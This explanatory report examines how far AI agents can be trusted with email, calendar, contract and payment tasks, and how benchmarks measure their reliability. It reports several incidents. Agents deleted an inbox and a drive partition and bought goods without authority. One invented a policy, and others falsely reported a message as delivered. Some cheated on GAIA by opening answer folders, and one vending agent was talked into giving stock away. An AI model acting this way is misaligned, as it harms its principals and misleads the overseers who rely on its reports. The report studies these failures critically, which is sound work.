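# AI agents for administrative and financial tasks: how reliable they are, and how their authority can be widened in stages

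## What it means to delegate office and money tasks to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, that carries out a task over several steps by operating other software, such as an email account, a calendar, an accounting package or a payment service. Definitions vary, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, reasons about it with some autonomy and acts towards goals that a user has set. An agent can send an email or pay a bill itself, whereas a chatbot's answer changes nothing until a person acts on it. The person or firm an agent acts for is the principal. The counterparty is the person, firm or other agent on the other side of a meeting request, negotiation or contract.

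In an invented example, a twelve-person architecture practice pays a cleaning company $1,200 a month under a contract that ends on 31 January. In early December the owner tells the firm's agent to renew the contract for another year and try to get the price down. This instruction involves four jobs: arranging a meeting with the cleaning company's manager, negotiating the price, agreeing the terms, and paying a deposit of one month's fee. The owner has not said what the highest price she would accept is, whether the agent may accept an offer, or whether the contract should still include the window cleaning that her staff complain about.

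### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its actions. The model and harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the owner's instruction and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a mailbox search for "cleaning contract". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads before producing its next call. Through further calls, the agent opens the contract, finds the end date and notice period, looks up free slots in the calendar and writes to the cleaning company's manager. When the manager replies two days later, the harness passes the reply to the model and the loop resumes. It ends when the model produces a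 final message instead of a tool call, or when the harness stops it.

If the model misreads the notice period early in this loop, every later step builds on the wrong date, and the owner may see only a polite email that went out too late. Wang and colleagues include this among their types of failure, in which an agent can keep working from an incorrect picture of the situation. The owner's instruction and the cleaning company's email also both reach the model as text, so a stranger can try to hide instructions in a message or a web page. But the model never touches the mailbox or the bank directly. The harness executes each call, so software outside the model can refuse an action whatever text the model has produced.

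Some newer products start the loop without waiting for a request. OpenAI's personal agents, which the company calls dots, look through connected accounts for useful news. According to the help pages quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the tools for this unprompted work can read and take private notes, but cannot send messages, change content in other apps or control a browser.

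### Access and authority

An agent's access is what it is technically able to do with the accounts and tools it holds, while its authority is what the principal has agreed it may do. Suppose a principal connects her mailbox with permission to read, send and delete, then asks the agent to suggest which old messages could go. The agent is able to delete messages but has authority only to list them. If it deletes them, it has overreached, even if every one was junk. Blaze Media (2026) recounts that an OpenClaw agent deleted the entire inbox of a safety researcher at Meta. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a journalist asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find inexpensive eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card.

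An agent's access tends to be wider than its authority because most services grant access in large blocks. Business2Community's *1Password for Claude* (2026) examines a password manager that asks the user to approve each login before Anthropic's model Claude signs in to a website. The approval keeps the password away from the model. Once signed in, though, the agent may be able to buy things, change settings or open sensitive records anywhere on that site. Small firms are more exposed than large ones because their staff often share a few logins and keep payroll, tax and banking passwords in one vault.

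The trade-off between usefulness and risk in delegation predates AI. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who looked into hiring a personal assistant and said that such a person either can act fully on your behalf, and so could defraud you, or can do nothing useful. Some providers of AI agents now offer levels of access between these two. Muse, Meta's personal agent, lets people choose whether it only reads their mail or also sends mail on their behalf, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The investor David Sacks, quoted by Blaze Media, called read-only access to bank accounts a sensible interim step and said that full access with the customer's own login carries a different category of risk.

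Finer settings help only partly, because people are vague about how much authority they are giving. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* advises users to state that a budget is a spending limit and not permission to buy. Similarly, if the cleaning company offers $1,150 a month, the architecture practice owner's request might authorize the agent to accept, or she might expect to hear the offer first. No mailbox setting can resolve this, so the agent has to infer what she meant or ask her.

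### Four degrees of delegation

Engineers have divided automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. Office work needs only four levels, distinguished by who takes the last step.

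| Degree | What the agent does | In the cleaning contract |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Reads records and recommends, but changes nothing | Reports that the contract ends on 31 January and that a rival charges less |
| Drafts | Prepares a message, booking or payment for a person to send | Leaves an email asking for $1,100 a month in the drafts folder |
| Acts after approval | Carries out an action once the principal has accepted that action | Shows the owner the final wording and recipient, then sends |
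| Acts alone within limits | Carries out actions without asking, inside limits that the principal set beforehand | Books the meeting in any free weekday slot |

An agent that only drafts emails needs less access than one that sends them after approval, even though a person sees the email either way. The firm can withhold the ability to send from an agent that only drafts. If the agent sends after approval, the firm depends on the approval prompt appearing every time and on somebody reading it. Written rules like those Tom's Guide recommends, such as "draft but never send", reduce an agent's authority without changing its access.

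An agent can have a different degree of authority for each action. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), Anthropic's agent Duet can prepare briefings on its own but must ask before making a payment, and it may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves. Users can often choose how much an agent does without their approval. Anthropic's browser agent works either with manual approval or with an automated safety check that reviews each action in the user's place. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises people to supervise the agent closely, or return to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

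An agent with less autonomy can still cause harm. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when the user took part in each of the system's contributions (453 incidents) and when the agent led the work (242). These counts do not show which degree of autonomy is safer, because the collection includes voice assistants and companion chatbots, and public reports do not reveal how often agents fail. The comparison does support the narrower claim that failures take a different form as autonomy rises. A user can ignore a wrong suggestion, though *Defining AI Agents* (2026) warns of over-reliance even at the first level of autonomy. When the agent has already acted, the user may learn of the mistake from the counterparty.

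### What makes a task high-stakes

How far to delegate an action depends on the consequences of a mistake, above all on whether anyone can undo it. The owner can restore an archived email with one click but may be unable to recover a permanently deleted one. While clearing one project's cache, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and Wang and colleagues note that recovery largely failed. Reversibility also depends on the protections attached to an action. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, and Meta says eligible purchases carry a return guarantee, which makes a mistaken order much less serious. A cardholder can usually dispute a charge, while money sent by bank transfer is often hard to recover. Duet's rules fit this pattern, since they allow card purchases with approval and forbid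 transfers between accounts outright.

The size of a possible loss is easy to misjudge because an agent can commit the firm to spending money without making a payment. The deposit on the cleaning contract is $1,200, but the email in which the agent agrees to another twelve months at the present price commits the firm to $14,400. Without an early-exit clause, the firm may owe most of that even if the cleaners turn out to be useless. A safeguard that covers payments but not emails would catch only the smaller mistake.

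The risk grows further when a counterparty is involved, because somebody outside the firm can now rely on what the agent wrote. Once the cleaning company has accepted an offer, the owner needs its consent to withdraw. At the software firm Cursor, a support agent that replied to customers as "Sam" explained a login bug by citing a single-device policy that did not exist. Customers took the answer as official, and Wang and colleagues mention public complaints and reports of cancelled subscriptions. Counterparties also have their own interests and may press the agent to serve them. In another incident from the same collection, people persuaded a vending agent that ran on Claude to give items away and set prices to zero over three weeks, until the venture went broke.

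The four jobs in the cleaning contract therefore carry quite different risks. Scheduling the meeting involves an outside party, but little money is at stake and either side can move it. A careless opening offer may lose the firm some money, but it doesn't bind the firm to anything. Agreeing the terms commits the firm to paying an outside party a large sum, and is hard to reverse. The deposit is a modest sum, but the firm may never recover it if the agent has taken the account number from a forged invoice.

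### What agents offer in December 2026

Products on sale or in preview can attempt all four jobs. Microsoft's Copilot assistant became able in April to answer invitations, resolve clashes and reschedule one-to-one meetings in Outlook, initially for customers in an early-access programme, according to Business Standard's *Copilot can now draft emails in Outlook, manage calendar with your prompts*. Microsoft followed on 17 November with Autopilot, an agent that chases up emails and prepares meetings over days or weeks without new instructions each time. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」* (2026) describes a first release to some US customers, in which each agent has its own identity, so administrators can trace its actions and cut off its access. Google's Gemini workplace agent, unveiled in October, works with Gmail, Google's document and spreadsheet tools, Slack and Microsoft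 365, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026).

Meta advertises that Muse, which it launched in September, can negotiate for its users, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. Anthropic's Claude for Small Business package, released in May, connects to QuickBooks, PayPal and DocuSign and offers tools for chasing invoices and reviewing contracts. Nothing goes out without the owner's approval, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic rolls out Claude for Small Business with 15 pre-built workflows*. In October, Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview for some US subscribers. It checks for unpaid invoices, prepares payroll for review and routes contracts for signature, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude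 Duet* reports that it can also send invoices and issue refunds through Stripe.

Muse, Duet and dots can all pay online without exposing the user's real card details. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, extends dots to Plus subscribers worldwide but limits the ChatGPT Wallet payment feature to Plus and Pro users in the United States, who review and approve every purchase. So agents usually start out needing the user's approval to spend money or send mail. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* gives an example from OpenAI in which a tester's dot found that its user had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the user agreed. But Muse completes some "low-risk" tasks without approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*, and users of dots can write their own rules about which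 actions need approval.

A product page that lists a function is poor evidence that the function works well. Anthropic itself says that Duet can misjudge urgency or misread context and is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets. Republic World's *Meta Launches New AI Agent That Can Access Other Apps* says Meta's staff reported mixed results with Muse in the week of its launch. One employee praised its handling of a three-week honeymoon, while another said it got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Some companies, including Amazon, Kohl's and United Airlines, block outside agents, according to Blaze Media. Only 24% of customers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay in a survey cited by PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

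### Why skill at software and mathematics does not settle the matter

The strongest models of late 2026 are excellent programmers and mathematicians, and some of that skill surely carries over to office work. An agent that can keep track of a long programming job should be able to keep track of a contract renewal. But errors in code and formal proofs can often be found quickly, because a programmer can run tests and a computer can check a proof line by line. The cleaning contract has no such check. The instruction is vague, the cleaning company doesn't reveal its lowest acceptable price, and the firm may not notice a bad clause until it tries to end the contract.

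A capable agent may still exceed its authority. In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, because it fell slightly short of the company's standard for keeping to the tasks and permissions it had been given, according to a safety executive quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that companies must separate an agent's powers from its intelligence, UA.News reports in *Microsoft makes Office apps available in Copilot*. Ordinary test scores can miss this difference. Wang and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks fix the user's role in advance and then test whether the model behaves safely. The benchmarks do not vary what the user was told, when the user could have stepped in, or whether anyone could reverse the result, although the harm from a mistake in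 office work depends heavily on all three.

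## How agent reliability is measured and where it stands

Most tests of AI agents report a success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly when it tries each one once. But an agent doing office work has to repeat tasks, such as paying the cleaning company every month, and the owner of the architecture practice cannot tell from a success rate whether the tasks that went well once will go well again.

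### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose the practice tests two agents repeatedly on the same 100 tasks, and each gets 90% of its attempts right. One agent is steady. It completes the same 90 tasks every time and fails the same ten, perhaps because all ten involve invoices in a foreign currency. The other is erratic, with a one-in-ten chance of failing any task on any attempt. The owner can handle the foreign-currency invoices herself and give the steady agent the rest. She has to check everything the erratic agent does, because it may fail next month on an invoice that it has handled correctly all year.

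The measure pass^k distinguishes these two agents. Steel's *τ-bench* page defines it as the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, and a benchmark averages this probability over its tasks. With k = 8, the steady agent scores 1 on 90 tasks and 0 on the other ten, for an average of 0.90. The erratic agent scores 0.9^8, or about 0.43, on every task, so it is more likely than not to get a monthly job wrong at least once in eight months.

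An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The steady agent again scores 0.90 on pass@8, while the erratic agent scores 0.99999999. This measure suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a function, run the tests and keep a version that works. It doesn't suit the practice, which can't send the cleaning company eight acceptances and keep the best one.

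### How small errors multiply

The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a job. Renewing the cleaning contract might take 20 steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. At 99% per step, an agent completes 20 steps without error 82% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. To complete 20 steps without error 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

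Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts, because their steps aren't independent. An agent that searches for a misspelt supplier may see an empty result and search again, so one slip need not ruin the job. Mistakes also cluster. A badly scanned contract may cause five mistakes in one renewal while the next nine go smoothly, which leaves more renewals free of error than the formula predicts. But an agent may also get worse as a session grows longer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after long exchanges made its behaviour unstable, and lists the rate at which errors build up over a long session as an open question. The formula therefore shows how demanding long tasks are, but it can't predict how often a particular agent will finish one.

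### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can kill. Engineers there define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. The team argues that this definition does not yet fit AI agents, because nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will receive, and because an agent may get the right result in an unsafe way. They instead measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, using twelve metrics that each run from 0 to 1.

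The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two existing benchmarks. The 165 questions from GAIA require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer. People get more than 90% of these questions right. In τ-bench, the agent works as an airline customer-service representative, looking up and changing bookings for a customer played by a second language model. A program then compares the final state of the booking database with the correct one. τ-bench is closer to office work because the agent must follow a written policy and can pay out money.

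Both benchmarks needed fixes. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. An agent that correctly and confidently refused was scored as both wrong and overconfident. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a live results page, agents could cheat on GAIA by opening a folder that contained the answers, and some went straight to copies of the benchmark online. The team blocked both methods for the final version. It also added a missing software component, without which agents had failed every task with an Excel file.

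The protocol called for five runs of each task, with the randomness in the models' word choice switched off where the provider allowed it. Results can still vary, because tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can lead a model to choose a different word and then take a different action.

### Consistency

The main consistency metric, outcome consistency, measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that grants a refund correctly in three out of five runs has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04 on that task. Four successes give 0.36, and five give 1.

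Five failures out of five also give 1, because the metric is designed to measure consistency regardless of success. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, completed only 20.5% of its attempts at the airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. It mostly failed the same tasks each time. Over a long series of runs, the steady agent in the earlier example would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.71, because the results of a short series often all match by chance.

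Rabanser and colleagues report that outcome consistency remains low across all the models. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a success rate of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829 for OpenAI's model, from April 2026. These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five in the paper's protocol, because 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts rounds to it. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 tasks and mixed results on five. It must then have completed 18 or 19 tasks on all three runs (a pass^3 of about 0.7) and 23 or 24 at least once (a pass@3 of about 0.9).

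Consistency scores from before the final version of the paper are too low. The original formula had a statistical error that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so four successes in five attempts counted the same as three. The team corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the error.

The remaining consistency metrics compare the agent's actions and its use of time and money across runs. Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Costs also vary between runs, especially on GAIA. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem, so their runs vary more.

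### Robustness

To measure robustness, the team reran the tasks under three kinds of disturbance and divided the new success rate by the original one, capping the result at 1. In the first kind, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. The second changed the format of the data, for example from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. In the third, software made some of the agent's tool calls fail, as happens when a server times out.

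Most models scored close to 1 on the format changes and tool failures, but the result for tool failures is weaker evidence than it looks because few of the failures reached the agent. The software picked one call in five for a fault, but in the paper's pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. About a tenth of the faults remain after all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. An accounting service that goes down for an afternoon would be a harder test.

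Rewording caused more trouble. On GAIA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal success rate when given reworded questions, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Rewording did not lower GPT-5.5's success rate on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues think the airline setting protects agents because an oddly worded request still leads to one of a few permitted actions, whereas an agent that misreads an open question may search for the wrong thing. By that reasoning, hasty wording is riskier in a request like "sort out the cleaning contract" than in a request to move a meeting.

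### Predictability

A firm can use an unreliable agent safely if the agent can identify when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Inspecting a model's internal calculations is another way to estimate confidence, but ordinary customers can't do that with the leading commercial models.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The team sorted tasks into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and weighted each gap by the bin's share of the tasks:

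calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and N is the total number of tasks. Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices. It reports 95% confidence on 60 of them and gets 80% of those right, then reports 70% confidence on the other 40 and gets 60% of those right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.87.

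Good calibration does not help the owner decide which invoices to check. An agent that gets 80% of its tasks right and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the owner can't use its ratings to find the mistakes. The team therefore also measured discrimination, which is the probability that the agent gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen task it completed than to a randomly chosen task it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

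Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, while discrimination has changed unevenly. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On the airline tasks, both models' discrimination was close to chance, at 0.53 and 0.52. OpenAI's models did better on these tasks. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 0.57, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. Even at 0.72, a failed task gets at least as high a confidence rating as a completed one in more than a quarter of comparisons, so a rule such as "pay the invoice if the agent is at least 90% sure" would let many mistakes through.

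### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much damage this could do. GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for breaches, such as changing a booking without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check, or giving in to a customer who argued against the policy. Compliance is the share of runs without a breach. Each run with a breach gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst one, and the harm score is 1 minus the average severity, so a higher harm score means less damage. The safety score combines them:

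safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

GPT-5.5 had a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400 on the airline tasks, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.936) × (1 − 0.400) = 0.962.

The team left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% might still have an excellent average. The same concern applies to the safety score, since that agent would score 0.99. GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.962, though high, reflects a breach in about one run in sixteen. The average severity of those breaches was 0.6, which is possible only if at least one received the top grade.

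Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach across all the models. For a firm that wants to hand over its payments, this matters more than how the models rank. Newer models break the rules far less often than Claude 3 Haiku, which broke them in nearly two-thirds of its runs. Progress is harder to see among recent models. GPT-5.2 had slightly better compliance than GPT-5.5, at 0.949, although the difference amounts to a single run.

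### Whether agents have become more reliable

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The predictability measure is the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The table gives Princeton's scores for six of the models on the 26 airline tasks.

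| Model | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
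| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which their capability rose rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. The team reached the same conclusion in the first version of the study, which covered 14 models and 18 months of releases and which they summarised in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*.

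Reliability has improved less than success rate, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference, partly because reliability scores start high and have little room to rise. Averaged over both benchmarks, the weakest model on the tracker has a success rate of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while Gemini 3.5 Flash has 80.0% and 0.85. Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore closes about three-quarters of the weakest model's gap to a perfect success rate and about half of its gap to a perfect reliability score.

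The framework also misses most of an improvement that a customer would notice. Outcome consistency barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, since mixed results fell only from six airline tasks to five. But the number of tasks completed on all three runs rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19. The owner of the practice wants jobs done correctly every month, and by that standard GPT-5.5 is much better. Almost all of this improvement came from a higher success rate, which the framework is designed to separate from consistency.

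### Would better models make the measure redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that raising the success rate isn't enough to make a model reliable, because two models with the same success rate can behave very differently, as the steady and erratic agents do. They accept that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but note that current models are far from perfect accuracy.

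Each side is partly right, because the formula for outcome consistency allows a narrower range of scores as an agent's success rate approaches 100%. An agent with a success rate of 80% can have an outcome consistency between 0.36, if it has the same chance of failing every task, and 1. The lowest possible score is 0.81 at a success rate of 95%, and 0.96 at 99%. A separate consistency score therefore adds a lot of information about today's agents, but would add little for an agent that was nearly perfect.

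The objection applies more strongly to the predictability score. An agent that succeeds on 79.5% of tasks and reports 79.5% confidence on every one would get a Brier score of 0.837, even though its confidence would give no indication of which tasks it had failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844. Much of the rise in this score over the years reflects higher success rates, so discrimination is a better guide to whether an agent can flag its own mistakes.

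An agent's success rate does not measure how serious its failures are. An agent that fails one task in a hundred might file a receipt in the wrong folder, or it might pay a year's fees to the wrong account. This is the best reason to keep measuring more than success, and it holds however good the models become.

Agents are also far from perfect accuracy on harder work. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any model in the Princeton study, ranked first on APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks, by completing 43.5% of them at the first attempt, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. In Toloka's study of routine enterprise tasks, *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5 led 18 models by solving 52% of tasks on all five runs. Both companies designed their own tests, and different tasks would give different percentages.

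A reliability score can also mislead on its own. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an agent that succeeded on only 25.7% of tasks but had an overall reliability of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded on 76.2%. The weaker agent is reliable mainly in that it fails consistently, so a buyer needs both the success rate and the reliability score. Rabanser and colleagues would require higher reliability from an agent that works without human review.

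The Princeton results are a limited guide to office work. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and with only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the success rate by almost four percentage points. The team ran each benchmark with a single harness, and the same models might score differently with another. GPT-4o, which judged the rule-breaking, is older than nearly all the models it judged and makes mistakes. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no models from after May, so it cannot show whether the newest agents still fit the pattern. The tests measure how often an agent makes mistakes with honest customers, such as refunding the wrong amount, but they leave out deliberate attacks such as forged invoices.

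## Email and calendar work

The Princeton tests leave out mail and calendars, where many office agents start, but several studies from 2026 cover them. Suppose the owner of the architecture practice, in New York, tells her agent, "Find an hour next week for Daniel, me and the cleaning company's manager to discuss the renewal." Daniel, her business partner, is working in Lisbon that week. To book the meeting, the agent has to find the right emails, work out who the people are, find a time that suits all three, create the event and tell everyone.

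### Where a scheduling request goes wrong

The agent begins by searching the mailbox and calendar. It may pick up last year's renewal thread instead of the current one, or miss a meeting that is already booked. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives the example of moving a dentist appointment to 4 p.m. The agent must search for the appointment to get its identifier before it can change the time. A tool for creating events also looks relevant, but an agent that picks it will leave the user with two appointments.

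Next, the agent has to find the right address for each name. The mailbox may contain two Daniels, or the cleaning company may have a new manager. An agent can also hide this kind of mistake. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and other services. When Slack returned a channel-not-found error, two of the models posted their message to Slackbot, Slack's automated helper, and reported that the message had reached the intended person.

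To find a free hour, the agent must read each calendar completely. In an example from *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), an agent wrote a short program to read three people's calendars, but the program recognised the meetings and missed their times. After a correction, the program found eight, six and six meetings, and the agent booked a slot that clashed with none of them. Without the correction, the agent could have taken busy hours for free ones. The owner's agent probably cannot see the cleaning manager's calendar at all and must propose times by email.

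Lisbon is usually five hours ahead of New York, but for a few weeks a year the difference is four hours, because Europe and the United States change their clocks on different dates. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven language models on problems like this. GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% of 500 realistic questions exactly right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Both are small, cheap models, and larger ones probably do better. A harness can also leave the conversion to ordinary calendar software, which applies the rules exactly but can't determine whether "3 p.m." in Daniel's email means Lisbon time.

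When the agent creates the event, it fills in a start, an end, a time zone and a list of attendees. A calendar service may reject an event with a missing field, but it will accept one on the wrong day. *Agent-Diff* (2026) lists errors that agents make, including confusion about time zones, confusion between past and future events, and forgetting a completed action and repeating it. Repeating an action could send the cleaning company two invitations.

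### EmailBench

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents complete whole email and calendar jobs. A Microsoft team wrote 206 tasks for a simulated mailbox with 65 messages, 15 calendar events and 15 contacts. The mailbox belongs to Vince Kaminski, a former head of research at the energy company Enron, but the messages are invented. In May 2026 the team tested eight model configurations, giving each the same 46 tools and up to 15 rounds of the agent loop per task.

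For most tasks, software checked the final state of the mailbox or looked for particular text in the agent's answer. A language model also graded every task against written criteria. A task passed if its overall score was at least 0.5 and it met every criterion the team had marked as critical.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 69 tasks (33.5%), and GPT-5 did worst, passing 20.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed most tasks even though 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls ran without an error. A search can run without an error and still return the wrong emails, and an agent can stop before making all the calls a task needs. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 71 tasks without calling any tools.

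Results varied widely by type of task, as these examples show.

| Type of task | Tasks | Passed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Best of the eight configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising folders | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Setting up mail filters | 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Sending and changing messages | 15 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Finding and analysing messages | 39 | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| Contacts | 12 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
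| Changing the calendar | 12 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Reading the calendar | 12 | 8.3% | 25.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse when a task involved more applications, such as mail, contacts and the calendar. It passed 37.7% of tasks with one application, 34.0% with two, 16.7% with three and 14.3% with four, though the last figure is one task out of seven. The owner's meeting request involves at least three applications.

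### How far to trust the 33.5%

The benchmark has serious flaws, most of which Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Each configuration attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. The top model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only eight more tasks than the second, Claude Opus 4.1.

Some tasks were also impossible to do as written. The agents had no tools for project boards, the staff directory or contact groups, and 30 tasks named a user other than Kaminski although every run used his mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 48.1% of the 54 affected tasks, and its pass rate fell to 28.3% when Singh and colleagues removed them. The language model was the only grader for a larger share of these tasks than of the rest, and it was given only shortened records of what the agents had done. The configuration labelled o3 even passed two of the ten project-board tasks without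 any board tools. Some passes therefore probably reflect lenient grading.

Other faults made the scores too low. One task was to report the percentage of unread emails from each sender. The team wrote a search pattern to match any percentage, but the software searched for the pattern's literal text, which no sensible answer would contain. The grading model also marked Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer wrong in this case, but the same fault could fail a correct answer.

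The simulated mailbox could also mislead an agent that checked its own work, because the message list still showed moved messages in their old folders. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to sort the inbox into three new folders. It created the folders, moved messages into them and listed the inbox again. It then created the same three folders a second time and kept listing messages until it reached the 15-round limit. The unchanged list may have confused it, though a better agent might have trusted the confirmations it had already received.

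The 16.7% for calendar changes is one of the least trustworthy figures in the study, because the calendar tasks also had problems. The simulation dropped the minutes from event times, so a meeting from 9:00 to 9:30 would start and end at 9:00. Four of the 15 events had no duration, but some grading criteria assumed the correct times. The standard instructions also left out the simulated date, 15 October 2001, so unless the request supplied it, an agent had to work out what "tomorrow" meant from the messages.

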